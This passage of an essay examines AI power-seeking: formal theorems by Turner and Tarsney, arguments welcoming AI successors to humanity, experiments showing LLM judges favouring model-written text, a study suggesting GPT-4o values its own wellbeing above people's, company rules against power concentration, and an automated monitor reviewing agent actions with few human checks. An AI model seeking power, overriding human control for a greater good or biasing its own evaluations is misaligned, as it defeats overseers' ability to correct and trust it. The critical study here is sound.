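Bostrom says that power helps with a wide range of goals, and several researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. In Thorstad's notation, its power in state *s* is

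Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present state, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. An agent has more power where we would expect it to do better without knowing its goals.

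The theorem relies on a counting argument. An agent might be able to shut down for good, or stay on and then choose between painting and reading. The three outcomes can be worth 3, 2 and 1 in six possible orders. Shutting down is worth 3 in two of them, so the agent does best by staying on in the other four. With nine pastimes instead of two, staying on is best in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the paths open to the agent from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state gives at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

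Thorstad's main criticism is that an actual agent pursues the goals it has, not shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have had the swapped values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him prefer a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of a system that has learned its values reasonably well.

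He also offers an alternative to shutting down, which he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled rewards favour entering it. So either we can disarm dangerous systems by telling them about Dreamland, or the number of states open to an agent is a poor guide to what it will do.

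A defender can fairly reply that designers don't yet know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend, so some ignorance about its goals is appropriate. But that ignorance is not evidence that every shuffle is equally likely. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, concede that trained agents may be far from optimal, and they extend the analysis to other ways of making decisions. Thorstad adds that "power" in these theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

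### Power without knowledge of the goal

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, seeks a more general result than the earlier theorems, which assume that the agent adds up rewards over time and make particular assumptions about its surroundings. Tarsney assumes only that the agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and that it maximises expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the value it places on each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total.

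Tarsney calls a set of probabilities for the final outcomes a lottery. Each position in the tree gives the agent certain lotteries to choose from, and roughly, the agent has more power when that range is wider. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he imagines drawing its utilities at random. He doesn't say exactly how, but he sets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not make an assignment more or less likely, no range of possible assignments may have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care which outcome occurs.

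Tarsney then defines "a wider range" in four ways and asks, for each, which of two positions such a random agent would choose.

| One position gives more power than another if its lotteries | A random agent |
| --- | --- |
| include all the other's and some more | is more likely to choose it than the other |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | almost certainly chooses it |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's and some more | is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
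| extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | is more likely to choose it than the other |

A relabelled copy is the same set of lotteries with the outcomes swapped, so a choice between tea and coffee might become a choice between beer and wine. On all four definitions, then, agents with unknown goals lean towards power to some degree, or at least don't lean away from it.

Tarsney thinks the first two results are informative, though they may look trivial. He quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, it is a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney's definitions, however, don't mention the agent's own ends. A dead agent has only one lottery, and a living one could normally get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival counts as a gain in power. The results also imply that an agent may run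 some risk to reach a more powerful position.

He is frank about how rarely the first two definitions apply, because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities. Suppose an AI system can take control of a country's factories or of its ships, but not both. It might have the goal of supplying a million tractors or the goal of carrying grain to a distant island. These are its chances of success, allowing for the fact that ships can import tractors and factories can build a few ships:

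| | Tractors | Grain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories | 90% | 20% |
| Ships | 40% | 60% |

Factories would give an AI system more power if its goal is to make tractors, and ships would if its goal is to deliver grain. Whatever its goal, having both would give it at least as much power as having either alone, because it could leave either unused. But factories and ships each offer options that the other doesn't, so we can't say which gives the system more power without knowing its goal.

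Averaging doesn't remove the problem. If both goals count equally, the factories score 55 and the ships 50. If we split the grain goal into carrying wheat and carrying rice, each with the same chances as before, and count the three goals equally, the factories fall to about 43 and the ships rise to about 53. Only our list of goals has changed. To choose between the lists, we need to know which goals the system has, or which ones matter.

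Tarsney proves that this difficulty is general. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four, an agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, which values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney's conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind. So no ranking that covers every pair of positions can show which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

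We can still define a measure that covers every case. Tarsney considers one that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. The two positions in the example tie at about 0.65 on this measure, but nearly every agent in an easily pleased population would choose the first.

Absolute power is an exception. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not be in a better position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn a good deal from instrumental convergence about systems with a real chance of dominating the world, but rather little about systems that have to live among rivals, as even the most powerful people do.

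Tarsney is predicting choices rather than measuring worth, but his result is awkward for anyone who wants power to be a neutral measure of value. Goethe and Bismarck's empire each had abilities that the other lacked, so we can't say which had more power until we weigh those abilities against each other. The numerical scale in WP 710 would need such weights too. Absolute power needs no weights, but it ranks positions rather than the agents who occupy them, so the pi machine and a kind doctor would rank equally if each had it.

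### Successors to humanity

Some people would welcome AI systems taking over from humanity. The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that this succession is more or less inevitable. He argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will eventually gain resources and power. He encouraged people to see this as a great stage in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and to take pride in it as they might in their children.

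The last step of Sutton's argument, the only one that mentions power, is a prediction. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the successors would be better than we are. Nietzsche saw the difference between prevailing and being better when he protested, in WP 685, against turning the victory of the mediocre into a morality. Sutton's separate reason for pride is that designed beings would be a magnificent new thing for the universe to contain. Whether they would be magnificent depends on what they were like and not just on their being new, since a universe full of pi machines would also be new.

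Effective accelerationism comes closer to making power the standard. The movement began on social media in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its founding notes draw on thermodynamics to describe life and civilisation as processes that keep getting better at capturing free energy. They call for people to speed this up, with no special loyalty to biological bodies. But they also describe carrying the light of consciousness to the stars as a goal, so capturing energy isn't the whole standard.

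Nietzsche's question to the Stoics also applies to the appeal to thermodynamics. If the universe must move in this direction, why make a principle of it? An accelerationist can reply that the direction is fixed but we control the speed. He then needs a reason to prefer going faster, which physics doesn't provide.

Daniel Faggella, an American writer on AI, asks for more than power. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable, and of such moral value, that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. He requires it to have consciousness and autopoiesis. Biologists use "autopoiesis" for the way a living thing keeps producing its own parts, and Faggella extends it to a mind that keeps developing new abilities. Autopoiesis in this sense is close to power as growth, but consciousness is independent of power, since a mouse may be conscious and a vast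 network of machines may not be. Heylighen's analysis suggests that today's language models would meet neither requirement. He argues that they produce outputs for others and don't maintain themselves, and that they lack the vulnerable bodies he thinks feeling requires.

Wisdom and numbers are also standards of worth independent of power. Thorstad notes that one might resist the argument that AI threatens a catastrophe by suggesting that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than us, though he doesn't endorse this view. Anyone who does has to show that the successors would be wise, which, by Bostrom's thesis, doesn't follow from their intelligence.

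None of these arguments relies on Nietzsche. The American investor Marc Andreessen, an ally of the accelerationists, invokes him more openly than any other writer in this debate. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists Nietzsche among its patron saints, names the last man as an enemy and promises to make people into technological supermen. But Andreessen wants AI to make human beings stronger, not to replace them. His superman is a person with better tools, and he expects shopkeepers to benefit too.

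Defenders of succession can turn the judge-and-party objection against human critics who say that humanity should stay in charge. The objection discredits our claim to be the higher type, but the critics don't need that claim. They can object that if the successors weren't conscious, nobody would be there to enjoy the future, and a conscious machine could agree. They can also object that the people alive now don't want to be replaced. Even if the successors were better beings, that wouldn't entitle them to replace us, just as being more gifted doesn't entitle someone to evict a tenant.

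### Energy as a measure of progress

Accelerationists often measure progress by the Kardashev scale, which takes its name from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. In 1964 he sorted civilisations by whether they could use energy on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later proposed a formula that also gives values in between:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10,

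where *P* is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10¹³. The logarithm of that is about 13.3, so *K* = (13.3 − 6)/10, or about 0.73. To reach 1, we would have to use 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times as much.

This measure is at least precise, and anyone can apply it without first deciding who is superior. It also has some connection with human welfare, since people in countries that use very little energy tend to die younger, and a hospital can't run without electricity. But it counts only the energy used, not what people get from it. If engineers halved the energy that every lamp, car and furnace needs, and everyone went on living as before, the measure would fall from 0.73 to 0.70.

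The Kardashev scale also ignores who is using the energy. If Bostrom's pi machine wiped out humanity, there might be nobody left who cared about the decimals of pi. But if it captured 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the sun's output, it would still score 2.0, far higher than any civilisation we know of.

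## AI systems as judges of AI systems

An AI system's power is weak evidence of its values, so someone has to examine how the system behaves. Developers increasingly give this job to other AI systems. A language model can grade thousands of answers in the time a person grades a few, so companies use models to grade other models' work, screen job applications and monitor software agents. Researchers can therefore test the judge-and-party objection by experiment. They can show a language model two anonymous texts, one of which it wrote, and see whether it prefers its own, which nobody can do with the nobles of the *Genealogy*.

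### Human prose and model prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films. Each pair was really one item, described once by a person and once by a model. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some tend to pick whichever comes first.

The models' descriptions might simply have been better. To allow for this, thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what, and the team counted a preference as bias only where the models chose model-written text more often than people did. These are the results for text by GPT-4, an OpenAI model:

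| Item | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

For text by the older GPT-3.5, the gap was 37 points for products and 11 for papers, and it disappeared for films.

The comparison depends on people being able to detect any real difference in quality. The 2024 version, *AI-AI Bias*, concedes that the models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice something people miss. That seems unlikely when two advertisements contain much the same facts, but six judges for each kind of item are too few to settle it. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, also questions whether the models were responding to authorship, since nobody told them who had written the texts.

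The effect is larger still for job applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. They controlled statistically for quality, using measures such as length, tone and how well the summary matched the résumé, and the larger models still showed a bias of 67 to 82 per cent. A bias of 82 per cent means that, other things being equal, the model picks its own version 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times.

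Measures like these capture quality only roughly. The human summaries ran from 3 words to 1,216, and a formula may not fully account for how bad the worst were. So Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. The three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries, even where the human judges preferred the human one. In a simulated competition for four interviews, candidates who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to get an interview than equally qualified candidates who did their own writing.

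### A model's preference for its own work

A model that picks its own summary over a person's may favour its own writing in particular or model-written text in general. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested that it favours its own, reporting that models better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more.

The experiment by Laurito and colleagues can separate the two explanations because the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 of their trials. If models favour their own text, each should choose it more often than we would expect from how often all the models choose that text and how often that model chooses model-written text in general. For products, models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and one another's 77.5 per cent.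 Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for their own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6).

To see whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which model counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these did at least as well as the true assignment. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage, but it can't rule out one of two or three points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he warns readers that the answer bears on his business. Anyone can recompute his figures from the public counts, so we needn't rely on his impartiality.

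The results of the résumé experiment fit this picture better than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, models consistently prefer their own résumés to those of other models. But when Xu and colleagues controlled for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 15.5 per cent, Llama 3.3 showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. When they used human judgements to measure quality, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for its own résumés.

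*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) is the most damaging recheck of the earlier work on self-preference. Researchers had often measured self-preference by counting how often a model votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong. But a question the model got wrong is probably hard for it, so it might vote for any model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 per cent of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43 per cent of the time, so only the difference of 19 points can count as self-preference.

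Across 37,448 comparisons, this correction left only 10.4 per cent of the bias measured by the methods of four earlier studies, and half the results lost their statistical significance. The results of Panickssery and colleagues held up worst. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49 per cent of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries 18 percentage points more often. However, another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 has the same preferences as the models it was checking, the correction may be inaccurate. The demand for a measure of the measure is a practical problem here, and human graders would be the obvious remedy.

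*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels and compares each judge's excess preference for a related model with the same excess among six unrelated judges. Most pairs of related models showed some favouritism. In one pairing involving Llama 3, it was 5.2 points (interval 2.6 to 7.8). *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges only with one another and reports more mixed results. Judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points respectively, while a Qwen judge marked related models down by 2.8.

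Recognition may still matter in some tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests judges that mark work against a checklist, and uses a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. On a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge identified as its own and 1.48 for the code each judge found most predictable, so familiar style doesn't explain all of the self-preference.

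On this evidence, models strongly prefer model-written prose to human prose in some commercial settings, but prefer their own only weakly and unevenly. The stronger preference may come from similar training. Companies train their models on much the same writing and reward them for similar answers, so when five models agree that a model's advertisement is the best, we don't have five independent opinions.

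### Bias without a belief in superiority

None of this shows that a language model believes that it, or AI in general, is superior to people. In these experiments, the models chose between texts, not between their authors. An editor who likes short sentences will choose them in anonymous manuscripts, and so will tend to favor work like his own. He is biased, but that doesn't imply that he thinks he is a higher human being.

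Two findings make a belief in superiority an even less likely explanation. Roytburg and colleagues found that models were about equally uncertain when judging their own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers. When Xu and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, its bias fell from 79 to 30 per cent. A belief in one's own superiority would presumably be harder to remove, although GPT-4o's bias fell only from 82 to 61 per cent.

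An experiment with labels comes closer to measuring self-favouritism, because the label can change while the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that telling a judge that a text was its own changed the score and, as the title suggests, that labels moved scores in both directions. A judge that lowers a text's score when told the text is its own is hardly glorifying itself as Nietzsche's nobles did.

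### Trading AI interests against people's

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, bears more directly on how models rank themselves, because its questions are about outcomes and not prose. The researchers had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as a gain for some group of people and a gain for an AI system. They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain all the choices together. In their statistical model, the chance of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

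P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If A is worth 1 more than B and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better than smaller models' did. The researchers also calculated exchange rates by finding how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. From these rates they concluded that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This looks similar to the way Nietzsche's noble judges himself to be good.

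Critics object that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. A model forced to choose between A and B will pick one even if it would have called them equal when given the chance. In the data Żatuchin re-examined, the order of the options alone decided between 8 and 84 per cent of a model's choices, depending on the model and the texts.

Mazeika and colleagues can reply that random answers wouldn't fit a single scale so well, and that they put the options in both orders. That is a good reply to the charge that the answers are noise, but answers that are consistent under one form of question can change under another. A person may rank holidays consistently when asked about price, then rank them differently when asked about sunshine. A model might also have picked up a consistent pattern from fiction about robots. To show that GPT-4o puts itself first, researchers would need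 to get the same exchange rate from many differently worded questions that allow "equal" as an answer, and then find some sign of it in what the model does when carrying out a task.

### Written rules about power

Developers already tell their models how to treat power, although these questions remain unsettled. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. The company calls it the final authority on its vision for them, but admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses these principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. Claude is therefore one of the judges of whether it meets a standard it did not write.

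Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. Claude should also refuse to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To decide what is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether others can hold that person to account, and whether that person is acting openly.

Under the constitution, if Claude becomes convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should also suspect that someone has manipulated it or that its reasoning has gone wrong. Claude may admit that it can't answer an argument for crossing one of its absolute limits and still refuse to act on the argument.

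This rule applies the judge-and-party objection to Claude. It doesn't imply that every argument for Claude taking more power is unsound. Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude meets 21 persuasive arguments of this kind. One is sound, and the other 20 result from error or manipulation. If Claude can't tell which one is sound and acts on all of them, it will be wrong 20 times. Under the rule, Claude also refuses in the one sound case, and Anthropic accepts that a limit may sometimes be wrong in a particular situation.

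OpenAI takes a different approach in its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told them not to pursue any goals of their own as ends in themselves, such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, and not to try to benefit humanity on their own initiative. A ban on power as an end wouldn't by itself cover Bostrom's pi machine, which would acquire computers only as a means. OpenAI deals with means separately, by requiring its models to follow a ranked chain of instructions and stay within the scope people have agreed for a task.

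A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people think OpenAI's approach is safer, because a model that cares about the greater good could conclude that it has to override human control to achieve it, whereas a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. The commenter's first thought is that both companies' models will probably end up with long-term goals, and that OpenAI's will get theirs from the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The safety of an obedient model also depends on who gives the orders, since a perfectly obedient model would be useful to a ruler as ruthless as Cesare Borgia.

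Neither company's rules assume that power makes anyone higher, or that people rank above machines. Anthropic's rule rests on legitimacy, a standard independent of power. The rule also applies to both people and machines, since Anthropic counts a seizure of power as a catastrophe whether its own staff or AI systems carry it out.

But Anthropic still writes the standard. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, and asks who should amend it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Project Almira*, asks who would enforce the rule against concentrating power if a new chief executive or a hostile buyer took over the company. Claude's agreement with the rule would be weak evidence for it, because Anthropic trained Claude to agree.

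### Claude's rating of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that Anthropic's evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages.

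Anthropic's own models did the rating, so Claude was judging itself. Anthropic also had competing interests in the result. A high figure impresses investors, but it also supports the company's warning that AI development is moving dangerously fast. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

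A steady bias would distort the level more than the trend. Suppose Claude's ratings give it twice as much credit as a careful person would. The true figures would then be under 0.5 per cent in February and 13 per cent in August, and Claude's share would still have grown more than 26-fold. A bias that grew over the six months would be more serious. If models wrote more of the records in August than in February, and the rating model favours model-written text as models usually do, some of the rise could come from how the records were written. This is a guess, but Anthropic could test it by having people rate a random sample of the records without seeing Claude's ratings. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&amp;D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other companies could produce the same index with outside validation.

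According to figures published with the index, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50. That is one flagged record in 2,000, so safety depends heavily on whether the automated reviewers pick the right 50. The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

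### Outside evaluators and human judges

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what employees have. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match this commitment.

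Access matters because an outsider who sees only what the company publishes can't check the ratings behind the index. But an outside evaluator can still have a reason to soften its criticism if it depends on the company for income or continued access, or to look for dangers if its reputation rests on finding them. Using several organisations helps only if their interests differ and each can publish findings the company dislikes. In September these were still promises and plans, so they don't yet show how the evaluators will behave.

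Human judges of AI also have a stake in the outcome, because they may lose work, income or control to the systems they assess. Even the experiments on bias treat human choices as the neutral baseline. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36 per cent of the time, perhaps because they favoured human prose, although they could also say that they had no preference. But the same small group of judges leaned towards GPT-4's text for papers and films, which is some evidence that people can judge writing fairly when they don't know whose it is.

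People deciding whether an AI system should have more power can't judge blind, because they know they are human. Their stake in the decision makes them unreliable judges of whether humans are superior, but an evaluator doesn't have to believe in human superiority to do the job. The evaluator can report whether an agent went beyond its instructions, and someone with the opposite interests can check the same records.
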